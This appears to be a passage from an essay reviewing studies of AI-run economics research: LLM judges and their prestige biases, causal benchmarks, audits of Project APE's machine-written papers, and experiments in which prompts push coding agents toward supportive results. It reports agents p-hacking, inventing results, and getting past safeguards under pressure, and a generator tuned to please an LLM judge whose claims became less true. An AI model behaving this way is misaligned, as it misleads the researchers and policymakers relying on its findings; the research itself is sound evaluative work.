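They propose using the models for triage, with people reviewing the uncertain cases. Across the eight fields, the models were right 94.6 percent of the time on the tenth of pitches they were most confident about. But the test had equal numbers of pitches in each tier, and a machine's own proposals could be spread very differently. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 proposals belong in the top tier. The best models recognised 63 percent of top-tier pitches, so they would find about 13. If they also wrongly put 10 percent of the rest in that tier, they would add 98 more, and only about one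 in nine of their top-tier picks would be right.

### What journal prestige leaves out

Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, and warn that models trained on it may inherit a preference for incremental research and dominant theories. There is also a gap between what the model estimates and what a pipeline needs to know:

the model estimates P(journal tier | pitch, published)

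the pipeline needs P(claim is true | pitch)

The data included only articles published in journals, so the model had no examples of ideas that people tried and abandoned, although a pipeline's proposals will include many like them. Researchers also usually wrote the framing of these articles after they knew the results, so a pitch taken from a successful article may contain hints of its success that an untested idea can't have.

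Prestigious journals might reject weak research designs more often, in which case a paper's journal tier would be somewhat related to whether its claims are true. But the pitch omits the methods, so a study of the minimum wage would get the same score whether it compared neighbouring regions over time or just correlated wages with jobs. In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) used these models to score papers from Project APE based on 120-to-150-word summaries that did include the identification strategy. Even then, stating that a study uses difference-in-differences can't show that the trends were parallel.

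### Language models as referees

An LLM judge can score a research question from a prompt, without special training. However, the most detailed comparisons between LLM judges and experts use finished papers, which contain far more information than a proposed question.

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and other social sciences, and publishes their reviews. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, along with the scoring guidelines the experts had used. For each paper, the model wrote an assessment of about 1,000 words and then rated the paper on seven criteria. Each rating is a percentile, so 80 means better than 80 percent of recent serious research in the area.

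The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was 0.43 between pairs of experts and 0.52 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. An average is less noisy than a single rating, which makes it easier to agree with. With 1.9 experts per paper, the usual correction is roughly:

0.52 × √[(1 + 0.9 × 0.43) / 1.9] = 0.44

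On this measure, GPT-5 Pro's scores correlated with an expert's about as strongly as another expert's did. The sample is small, though, and the correlation between experts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66.

The model did worse on ordinary correlation, which also reflects how far apart the ratings are. The correlation was 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average, compared with 0.57 between experts. GPT-5 Pro tended not to give very high or very low ratings, and its average rating was higher, at 80.6 compared with the experts' 74.2. On claims and evidence, the rating closest to the question of causal truth, the rank correlation before the correction was 0.39 for the model and 0.40 for the experts.

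Two raters can also agree because the same plausible but flawed design persuaded them both. Klotzbücher and colleagues therefore treat the expert ratings as a noisy reference rather than as the truth.

They also compared written criticisms on 14 papers, using a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro. It raised nearly all the experts' main concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others. GPT-5.2 Pro also decided which criticisms matched, so the comparison depends partly on its judgment. The models may also have seen the papers or the published reviews in training. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, an earlier description of the project, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) planned to address this problem by testing papers whose reviews were not yet public.

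### Names, institutions and fake papers

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of four small or mid-sized models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.3. The models rated 1,220 economics papers from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is), as if refereeing for a leading journal. The set consisted of 1,000 papers from 100 ranked journals, 100 from unranked journals, and 120 fake papers written by language models.

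All four models gave higher average scores to papers from higher-ranked journals, even when names and journals were removed. But LLaMA's average score was 5.72, close to the maximum, while GPT-4o mini's was 3.69. A pipeline that keeps every idea scoring above 5 would therefore keep very different numbers of ideas depending on which model scores them.

More worryingly, GPT-4o mini scored the fake papers about half a point above papers from the 25 highest-ranked journals, after adjusting for length and field. The adjustment matters a lot because the fake papers averaged about 1,400 words and the published ones more than 12,000. The other models generally scored the fake papers about the same as, or slightly below, papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of the journals, which are still real journals.

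In a second experiment, the researchers put different names and institutions on 330 papers. GPT-4o mini scored a paper 0.39 points higher when it carried the name of a top male economist than when it was anonymous, a larger difference than the one between its scores for journals ranked 51 to 75 and those in the top 25. Gemma and LLaMA also favoured famous names, and all three models raised scores less for top female economists than for top male ones. Random names made no significant difference. All four models, including Claude, gave higher scores to papers labelled as coming from MIT or Harvard.

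Research in other fields has found similar results. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit of machine-learning papers in which language-model reviewers favoured papers from highly ranked institutions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before a model sees the paper. This is easy for machine-proposed questions, which have no famous author, but it doesn't make the model better at judging whether a claim is true.

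### Judged ideas and later results

According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), earlier research found that language-model reviews focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less weight than experts do. Prompting a model to rate novelty specifically may also give misleading scores. *HindSight* (2026) compared a model judge's scores for machine-generated ideas with whether similar research appeared over the next 30 months and had an impact. Ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to do worse. The judge preferred broad, ambitious statements, which rarely matched a specific published study. The comparison favours ideas that other people also had, so it could undervalue an original one.

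Human judges can also be wrong about an idea that nobody has tried. The best-known evidence comes from natural language processing research. In a blind study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts considered a language model's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. The system drafted 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas and had reviewers score the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the results. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. Before anyone carried them out, the model's ideas had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference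 that was not statistically significant.

The models that generated these ideas are now old, and current ones may do better. Reviewers in the experiment could also usually see from a benchmark result whether a proposed method worked, an advantage that social science often lacks.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

Another way to test a system is to create data from a known rule and see whether the system finds the rule. Liu and colleagues did this in the synthetic part of HypoBench, whose real datasets EXPERIGEN's builders used. They choose hidden features z, such as a student's grades and publications, and a rule f that turns them into an outcome, y = f(z). The rule is either a small decision tree or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to give each outcome a probability. A language model then writes text that contains the features. The system being tested receives only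 the text and the outcomes, so it has to work out which features matter and how they affect the outcome.

In the simplest college admissions task, students with an A in maths get in and everyone else is rejected. The researchers can make the task harder by flipping 10 percent of the outcomes, by requiring both an A and a publication, or by adding irrelevant details. In a task about voting, they can replace a plain statement of party support with an indirect hint in a social media post. The best methods recovered 93.8 percent of the planted hypotheses in the basic cases, but only 38.8 percent in the hardest.

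HypoBench mainly tests whether a system can find a pattern, while OpenHypBench, from *Searching for What Matters* (2026), tests causal claims. OpenHypBench uses the variable names and value ranges from 15 public datasets on subjects such as education, health and household finance, but replaces the real relationships with invented ones. These form a structural causal model for each dataset, with 351 planted mechanisms in all. Some variables are decoys that correlate with a true cause but have no effect on the outcome.

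A system receives between one and ten million rows of data and the name of the outcome. It has to propose complete claims, for example that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises a customer's chance of leaving by 6 percentage points. The evaluator then intervenes in the hidden model by setting the supposed cause to different values and recalculating everything that depends on it:

effect = E[Y | do(T = t₁), c] − E[Y | do(T = t₀), c]

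Here c is the group to which the claim applies, and "do" means that the evaluator sets T directly, so T no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. Economists can't run this kind of experiment on state minimum wages. In the table, precision is the share of proposed claims that passed this test, and recall is the share of planted mechanisms that the system found.

| System | Precision | Recall |
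|---|---|---|
| HypAgent, built for this task | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Language model that couldn't run code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Correlation mining | 0.00 | 0.01 |

More than half the claims made by HypAgent, the best system, failed. Some of these claims named a real cause but misstated the size of its effect, since the evaluator normally rejects a claim if the stated effect is off by more than 10 percent. HypAgent also missed 172 of the planted mechanisms. In 53 cases it did not find the relevant variable, and in the other 119 it found one but described the effect wrongly. When the step that refines claims and adjusts for possible confounders was removed, HypAgent's precision fell from 0.47 to 0.16.

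All the language-model systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models might score higher. But these scores may be too high, because another Claude model, Opus 4.8, proposed the planted mechanisms, and they may resemble what Sonnet would guess anyway. That could help explain how a model that couldn't run code still found a third of them.

Some newer benchmarks use more realistic material. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that synthetic settings simplify real observations, and asks systems to explain real scientific datasets. *Before the Action* (2026) includes tasks in which a model reads social science background and proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. However, evaluators can't check answers to real social questions against known equations, as they can in synthetic settings.

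### Tuning a system to please a judge

Developers who have no known answers to check a system against may be tempted to improve it by raising its score from an LLM judge. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tests how this affects whether the hypotheses are true. It uses two machine-learning datasets that contain the results of every combination of settings, so any claim can be checked exactly. A typical claim is that one change to a neural network helps more when another setting is in place. On the larger dataset, 198 of the 1,740 possible claims were true.

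In one part of the study, a program repeatedly rewrote the hypothesis generator's instructions and steps, keeping the changes that raised a judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three generators on both datasets, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46 to 68 percent. After a fall of that size, a generator that had been right 80 times in 100 would be right 26 to 43 times. The result comes from a single tuned set of instructions, so other attempts might reduce accuracy less. It still resembles the last row of the first table, where scoring makes the findings worse.

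Yang and Shi also found a selection step that helped. They measured it by how often claims were true beyond what other language models expected:

excess truth = sum of (T − π) over all the claims

Each claim adds T − π to the excess truth score. T is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and π is the probability a panel of other models assigned to the claim, corrected for the panel's usual errors. If the panel assigned a claim a probability of 30 percent, the claim adds 0.7 if true and subtracts 0.3 if false. The system drafted 30 claims and was told to keep the ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. With Claude Sonnet on the larger dataset, this selection step raised excess truth by 1.77 claims per run and the share of true claims from 79 to 83 percent. The reason it worked is unclear, because when the researchers separately asked Sonnet what it believed, its answers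 didn't match the selection rule.

### Questions, answers and causal truth

Yang and Shi could measure how much harm the judge did because their datasets listed the result of every possible change. No such dataset can exist for the minimum wage. Nobody has measured what share of true causal claims about real societies any of these scoring methods would keep, or what share of false ones.

A research question is also scored before there is an answer to check. "Does raising the minimum wage reduce teenage employment?" would get the same score whichever of the three possible effects in the invented example were true, so a pipeline that chose the question for its high score could still report the wrong effect.

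## What checks of 1,000 machine-written policy papers found

Finding out how often a pipeline gets things wrong requires checking its finished papers, ideally a large batch with the failures left in. Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich produced such a batch between January and April 2026. It contains 1,000 papers, each about the effect of a policy somewhere in the world. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) explain in *Verifying the Verifiers* that they didn't know how good the papers were, because hiring skilled reviewers for all of them would have cost too much.

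### From a policy to a paper

No step in APE requires human approval. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, runs the whole process. According to *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's published methods, eleven other models from seven providers help rank ideas, review drafts and audit code.

The pipeline looks for natural experiments, such as a law that took effect in some states but not in others. It then downloads all its data from public sources, such as surveys and government records. If the data aren't available, it should switch to another question instead of making data up. APE, like HLER, can therefore only study what someone has already measured.

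The agents save a time-stamped research plan before the analysis, according to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, an overview of the project's public files. Claude writes and runs the statistical code, mostly in the programming language R, and drafts the paper. Models acting as advisers review the draft, and others check any theory, the tables and graphs, and the prose. Another group writes journal-style referee reports, and Claude revises the paper to address them. Separate checks scan the code for invented data and try to replicate the results.

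### A tournament against published papers

A language model then judges a tournament in which finished papers are compared with each other and with 43 published papers, nine from the American Economic Review and 34 from the American Economic Journal: Economic Policy. It reads two papers at a time, without being told which is machine-written, and picks the better one. It also sees pairs with the order swapped, since a model can favour whichever paper comes first. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) names Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge in February. The lab later used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model built to process large amounts of text cheaply.

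The judge is instructed to reward new questions, credible identification strategies and openness about limitations, and to penalise weak designs and failed placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. A paper that fails the lab's integrity checks gets extra losses on its record.

The lab turns wins and losses into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed. Each paper has an estimated quality, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which shrinks as the paper plays more matches. The ranking uses a cautious score:

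score = μ − 3σ

A paper with μ = 25 and σ = 3 scores 16 and ranks below a paper with μ = 22 and σ = 1, which scores 19. A paper therefore can't reach the top through a few lucky wins.

The published papers win 82.9 percent of their matches. Zampa (2026) collected the ratings on 13 April for *Following the Crowd* and found average Elo scores of 1743 for the human papers and 1263 for the machine-written ones. A 480-point gap normally implies a win rate of about 94 percent. The actual rate is lower partly because scores vary widely within both groups.

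A win shows only that a small model preferred one manuscript to another. Zampa also points out that the judge may have seen the published papers, or earlier drafts, in its training data.

### Are the ideas or the execution worse?

Li tried to find out why the machine-written papers lose. He scored 912 of them and 41 of the published papers, leaving out two that were behind a paywall.

He scored the ideas with two of the models that Gong and colleagues had trained to predict journal tiers. Each model estimated, from a short summary, the probability that the idea belonged in the top tier. The average probability was 47.1 percent for the human papers and 16.5 percent for the machine-written ones. To score execution, he had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rate the full papers from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The weighted averages were 4.38 for the human papers and 3.84 for the machine-written ones.

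Li compared the two gaps using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the usual variation between papers:

d = (human average − machine average) / typical spread within the groups

The gap in ideas was 2.23 and the gap in execution was 0.90. The execution ratings break down as follows.

| | Machine-written | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of why the effect arises, and where else it applies | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
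| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Identification strategy | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 | 0.74 |
| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 | 0.55 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

The machine-written papers match the human ones only on robustness checks. An agent can easily produce many of these checks, and they can all share one mistaken assumption, so a good rating on them is only weak evidence that a causal claim is right. The gap in identification strategy matters more to whether causal claims are right, but a small model's rating can't establish that two regions were following the same trend before a policy.

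Only seven of the 912 machine-written papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. That is a demanding standard, since only about a quarter of the human papers would meet it if the two scores were unrelated. If the standard is lowered to the 25th percentile of human papers on each measure, 76 machine-written papers pass, and if it is lowered to the lowest human scores, 585 do.

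Li concludes that ideas account for about 71 percent of the quality gap. This figure is the idea gap divided by the sum of the idea and execution gaps, 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90), and it doesn't measure how much each gap contributes to losing. In the tournament, a paper's rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.398) than with its idea score (0.216), so a builder who wanted to win more matches might do better to work on execution first.

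The idea scores have another weakness. The models learned to recognise what leading journals publish, and every human paper in the sample came from a leading journal. Li's summaries also came from the papers' introductions, which their authors had years to polish.

The models put even the human papers in the wrong tiers. One model placed 30 of the 41 (73.2 percent) in the top tier. Only nine of the 41 came from the American Economic Review, which belongs there, so at least 21 of the 30 came from a journal that Li's instructions to the model list one tier lower. The same model put 88 percent of the machine-written papers in the top two tiers, while the second model was far harsher and gave them an average top-tier probability of 2.1 percent. The scores themselves mean little, but both models ranked the human ideas higher, which is some evidence of a real gap.

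### Most papers use the same design

Difference-in-differences is the main design in 74 percent of the machine-written papers and 24 percent of the human-written ones. Instrumental variables account for 5 and 17 percent, respectively. Regression discontinuity, which compares people or places just above and below a cutoff, accounts for 11 and 15 percent.

*AI One-Shot Papers* summarises an earlier count of 592 APE papers by the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham. Of these, 64.2 percent described their design as difference-in-differences or an event study, a closely related method, and 20 percent used regression discontinuity. That 20 percent is about 118 papers, more than the roughly 100 in Li's larger sample, so the two counts probably differ in how some papers were classified. Difference-in-differences was still far more common in both counts than in human research. Only about 35 percent of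 comparable working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research mention the method at all.

Li suggests that the choice of research design also narrows the range of questions studied. A pipeline that looks for policy changes in public data will mostly find questions that suit difference-in-differences and will rarely produce one that needs an experiment or a new survey.

Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that difference-in-differences looks mechanical but depends on judgment. The code is short and an agent can easily get it right, but choosing a comparison group requires knowing why some places adopted the policy and others didn't. In Li's sample, about 675 machine-written papers depend on parallel trends. If the pipeline repeatedly makes the same mistake when it picks comparison groups, hundreds of these papers could have the same kind of bias.

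### Papers on crowded subjects do better

Zampa tested whether the agents do better on subjects that many economists have already written about. He converted the abstract of every paper, along with 1,674,731 other economics abstracts, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. He then measured how close each paper was to its 100 nearest neighbours:

literature support = average of exp((similarity − 1) / τ)

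A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as abstracts become less alike. With τ = 0.1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, which is then divided by 100, while one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05. A high score therefore means the paper has many close neighbours.

Among 928 machine-written papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in literature support was associated with 45.0 more Elo points (95 percent interval, 6.9 to 83.1). A paper with a 45-point lead would have about a 56 percent chance of beating its opponent, compared with 50 percent if the two were rated equally. Among the 41 human papers, the corresponding increase was 10.8 points (95 percent interval, −34.3 to 56.0).

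Crowded subjects may help people as much as machines, because the interval for human papers is wide enough to include the 45-point advantage that machine-written papers had in those subjects. A direct test of the difference was inconclusive for Elo scores but significant for the cautious TrueSkill scores. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive but limited by the small human sample.

The judge could also cause the pattern, because a language model may find a paper on a familiar subject more convincing. Zampa thinks this can't be the whole explanation, since the human papers don't show the same pattern. However, that argument relies on the same 41 papers. He suggests having people judge some of the matches as a check.

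If the agents work better on familiar subjects, this weakens the case for using them to fill gaps in the literature. Supporters of automated testing would like machines to study subjects such as a county's bus fares, but the agents may perform worst where there are few earlier papers to imitate.

### Significant results and cautious prose

The economist Scott Cunningham looked at how the agents present their findings. He used Claude Code to collect 651 APE papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis, according to his post in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. He mainly wanted to learn what the agents treat as the normal way to report a policy evaluation, although the post's title is about whether they p-hack.

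A large set of papers can reveal p-hacking that no single paper would. Suppose 60 p-values fall between 0.04 and 0.05 but only 30 fall between 0.05 and 0.06, with no similar jump elsewhere. Some authors probably searched until they crossed the threshold, or left out results that missed it. In published research, journals can create the same jump by rejecting papers without significant results. APE releases its failures too, so journal rejection wouldn't explain a jump in its papers. APE also tells its tournament judge to reward a credible design with a null result, so a paper can win without a significant finding.

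In a later newsletter, *Claude Code 45*, Cunningham (2026) says the agents use public data, often choose a modern form of difference-in-differences, and write code that others can rerun. He finds them cautious and honest about their results, and thinks the production process compares well with that of human researchers. He also says they seem to try to test why an effect arises. The machine-written papers were furthest behind on this point in Li's ratings, but Cunningham and Li could both be right if the agents usually try and rarely get far.

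Cautious wording helps readers when it reflects how weak the evidence is. But a language model can also write cautiously just because economists do, and then a paper with a coding error will sound as careful as one without.

### The scan for errors

Before counting errors, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott defined them in the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists the kinds of mistakes a policy evaluation can contain. They don't claim the list is complete, and they expect to revise it.

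Automated scans of all 1,000 papers found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's headline result. The scans were finished by 6 September 2026, when the report was still being written. The Economist published the totals in November, and *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes them.

Other models had already reviewed these papers over several rounds as part of the lab's process. Evidently, either those reviewers missed many severe errors or Claude failed to fix them when it revised the papers.

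The 84.2 percent figure is the share of papers with a severe error, which may differ from the share with false causal claims. A paper can contain a severe error that doesn't change its main result, or reach the right answer by luck despite a broken analysis. The remaining 158 papers may also be wrong, since a paper like the one behind the invented +1 estimate could pass every check of its data and code.

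### Where an error can begin

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott use an imaginary paper to show what a verifier should check. The paper says that its data were downloaded from the US Census Bureau and analyzed with two-way fixed effects, a regression that removes constant differences between places and changes common to all places in a given year. It reports that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. Each statement is either true or false and depends on a different step in the pipeline. The table adds the causal claim itself and some ways these statements could be wrong.

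| What the paper says | How an error could begin | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The data come from the Census Bureau | The download script fetched a different file | Open the script and the saved data |
| The regression uses two-way fixed effects | The code leaves out the controls for year | Read the code |
| The effect is 15 points | The agent copied the number from an earlier draft | Run the code again and compare |
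| The p-value is 0.02 | The code treats people in the same state as independent | Recalculate it with states as the unit |
| The policy caused the increase | The agent chose a comparison group on a different path | Study why some places adopted the policy |

The line of code that sets how standard errors are calculated can determine whether a paper's headline result is statistically significant. An estimate of 15 points with a p-value of 0.02 has a standard error of about 6.4 points. If the policy applied to whole states, people in the same state share many influences, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. If the correct standard error is twice as large, about 12.9 points, the p-value rises to about 0.24 and the 15-point estimate is no longer significant.

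A critic can trace that mistake, because APE publishes the code, the data and the intermediate versions of each paper. The time-stamped plan may show whether the agent intended from the start to treat people as independent or made the change later. The mistake in the last row of the table is harder to trace, because it began at the design stage and isn't in the code.

### When the verifier is wrong

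The figure of 842 comes from a machine, which can miss errors and report false ones. How much this matters depends on r, the chance that the verifier flags a paper that really has a severe error, and f, the chance that it flags a paper that doesn't:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose r is 95 percent. If the verifier never flags a sound paper, the true share of papers with severe errors is 89 percent. If it wrongly flags 30 percent of sound papers, the share is 83 percent, and if it wrongly flags 60 percent, the share is 69 percent. So unless false alarms are extremely common, most of the papers have a severe error as the codebook defines it.

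The finding that no paper was free of errors is much weaker, because a verifier that raises an average of seven false alarms per paper, at random, would pass only about one in 1,000 error-free papers.

An argument about astrophysics in November 2026 involved false alarms of this kind. A widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, explains that the audit checked 659 papers in detail and that experts quickly recognised many of the supposed errors as the AI's own mistakes.

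His colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper's claim that its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He had no obvious reason to defend the paper, since he co-wrote one of the studies that criticise its claim. He also found that the AI's correction relied too heavily on an observational calibration that specialists generally avoid.

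Torrey reviewed only papers he already knew, so he can't provide a false-alarm rate for astrophysics, let alone for economics. Still, the dispute is a useful warning about errors that depend on judgment. A verifier can settle whether a table contains the number in the abstract, but two economists might disagree about whether a comparison group is poor enough to count as a severe error, which is closer to Torrey's case.

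Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested verifiers separately and found that the best one caught 99 percent of errors when a paper contained only one, but a smaller share when a paper contained several. The 1,000 papers may well contain several errors each, so the scan could also have missed some of them.

### Papers from leading journals

To compare the machine-written papers with human ones, The Economist worked with Refine, a company founded by the economist Ben Golub that makes an AI tool for finding errors in research. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the five leading economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person then checked it for serious errors. The scan flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. Ten percent of the papers had at least one grave error, though with a sample of 100 the true figure could plausibly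 be between 5 and 18 percent.

The Economist warns that the exercises behind the 10 percent and 84 percent figures are not directly comparable, though the gap between them makes the machines look very bad.

The checks used different definitions and procedures. A "severe" error in the CRED codebook may not be a "grave" one to Refine, and a person looked over Refine's results. Rates for published economics also vary widely with what the checker counts. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on the data and code behind 4,452 published articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be trivial, so this doesn't mean that 78 percent of the articles are wrong, and comparing that figure with APE's 84 percent could misleadingly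 suggest that machines are almost as good as people.

The papers had also reached different stages. APE's 1,000 include everything the pipeline finished, while Refine's 100 had passed review by some of the strictest referees in economics. In an invented example, economists submit 1,000 papers, half with a grave error, and journals accept 1 percent of the flawed papers and 9 percent of the sound ones. The journals publish five flawed papers and 45 sound ones, so the error rate is 10 percent among published papers, compared with 50 percent among submissions. APE's error rate should be compared with the real rate among submissions, which nobody knows.

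Refine may already have checked some of the 100 papers. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) quotes a report that several of the top five journals were trying the tool by March. Golub said then that it was finding problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had reviewed. If authors fixed those problems before acceptance, the later scan would have found fewer.

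APE writes only policy evaluations, while leading journals also publish theory, experiments and other kinds of work. A theory paper can have a mistake in a proof but not a bad comparison group.

Most of these differences probably make the human papers look better than a fair comparison would. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If only 10 percent of APE papers had serious errors, a verifier that catches 95 percent of bad papers would have to wrongly flag 83 percent of the good ones to produce the reported rate. So the machine-written papers probably contain serious errors more often than articles in top journals, but nobody can say how much more often, or whether they are worse than an economist's first draft.

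The comparison is also quickly becoming outdated, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the APE papers in early 2026 and newer models may make fewer mistakes in data and code. Cowen quotes The Economist on a study in which Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed from the original, the AI and the human authors were at fault about equally often, but with better models the humans were at fault more often. A newer pipeline might avoid many of the errors in the upper rows of the table above and still choose a comparison group that was following a different trend.

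Zampa suggests comparing machine-written papers with a broader range of human work, including unpublished and rejected papers. Researchers could use one verifier and one codebook to check a few hundred human working papers and a few hundred new machine-written ones that use the same designs. Economists who didn't know where each paper came from could then check a random sample of the errors the verifier reported and read some of the papers it passed.

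## Experiments on whether the request sways the agent's result

Project APE's papers can't show what the agents would have reported if someone had asked them for a particular answer. To find out, researchers give many agents the same data and question, change only the instructions, and compare the results. Because each agent starts with no memory of the others, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the instructions.

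### Pressure for a supportive result

Janet Malzahn, Andrew Hall and colleagues ran 640 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which analysed data from published political science papers. The researchers varied the stated goal and the pressure for a significant result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments on p-hacking by agents, ordinary requests and hints about the expected direction moved estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could get past a model's safeguards and inflate the estimates.

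The research design limits how far an agent can push an estimate. A study that leaves three yes-or-no choices open allows eight possible analyses, and one that leaves ten open allows 1,024. The kind of choice matters too. Adding or dropping a control variable should change little in a large randomised experiment, because the groups were alike on average to begin with, while using a different comparison group in an observational study can change the answer completely.

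*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) suggests that randomisation protects an agent's estimate from the request's influence better than it protects the agent's conclusion. The researchers ran nearly 5,000 analyses on three datasets, using two Claude models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. One dataset came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, another from American election surveys, and the third from football matches. The researchers fixed the quantity that each agent had to estimate but varied the request. Some requests described the hypothesis as implausible, as plausible or in neutral terms. Others encouraged the agent to look for support, either within normal practice or more aggressively.

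In all three datasets, a larger share of analyses supported the hypothesis when the request pressed harder for support. The gap between the most sceptical and most aggressive requests was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the randomised trial. Bertran and colleagues think the gaps probably differ because the underlying effects differ in strength. Calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference than asking for support.

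A second language model audited every run and rejected a third of them for problems such as invented results or a missing measure of uncertainty. It rejected 23 percent of the runs with a neutral request and 57 percent of those with the most aggressive one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 5 to 48 percent. In many runs, pressure therefore caused problems that an auditor could detect, at least with the full transcript. But the shift towards support remained among the runs that passed.

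These are 2025 models. In pilot runs, some made up whole sets of results or recalled the published football finding without analysing the data. Newer agents make fewer such mistakes, so evidence from agents whose analyses look competent is more useful.

### 73 human teams and 40 agent runs

The best benchmark for comparing agents with people is a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues. They gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, such as government spending on pensions or help for the unemployed. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Only eight of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

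Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this question to Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5). Each agent worked on it from scratch 20 times, each time writing a plan, running the analysis and stating a conclusion. The researchers compared these runs with 20 randomly chosen human teams. Each team or run counts equally in the percentages.

| | Regressions in total | Significant negative effect | No significant effect | Significant positive effect |
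|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 Codex runs | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| 20 Claude Code runs | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

Most regressions in every group found no significant effect. Claude Code ran about three times as many as the others, and the researchers take this as evidence against the fear that all agents will settle on one method. They also compared roughly 857,000 pairs of regressions from different groups on 174 choices, and no pair matched exactly.

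Running many regressions can still leave gaps. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10 percent of Claude Code runs and 5 percent of Codex runs. Claude Code's main analysis also put two measures of immigration, the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, into the same regression. None of the 342 human regressions did that. If a default like this is a mistake, all 20 runs can share it, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 20 separate teams.

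### A stated belief changes the methods

In the next experiment, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favoured tougher immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, where a negative number means immigration lowers support.

Claude Code shifted to a wider set of countries, adding Italy, Austria and Portugal more often, and simplified its regressions. Codex kept roughly the same countries and made its regressions more elaborate. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five of Claude Code's 20 runs and from three to four of Codex's. With only 20 runs per condition, none of these changes is individually distinguishable from chance.

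Human teams with anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views. These views were not randomly assigned, so the teams may also have differed in training or usual methods. The agent experiment provides clearer causal evidence, but the belief in it was only a sentence in a prompt, and an agent has no career or reputation invested in that belief.

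### A request for support changes the verdict

A third version of the prompt asked the agent to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that fitted the hypothesis best.

| Agent and request | Regressions with a significant negative effect | Runs that concluded in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, asked for support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
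| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
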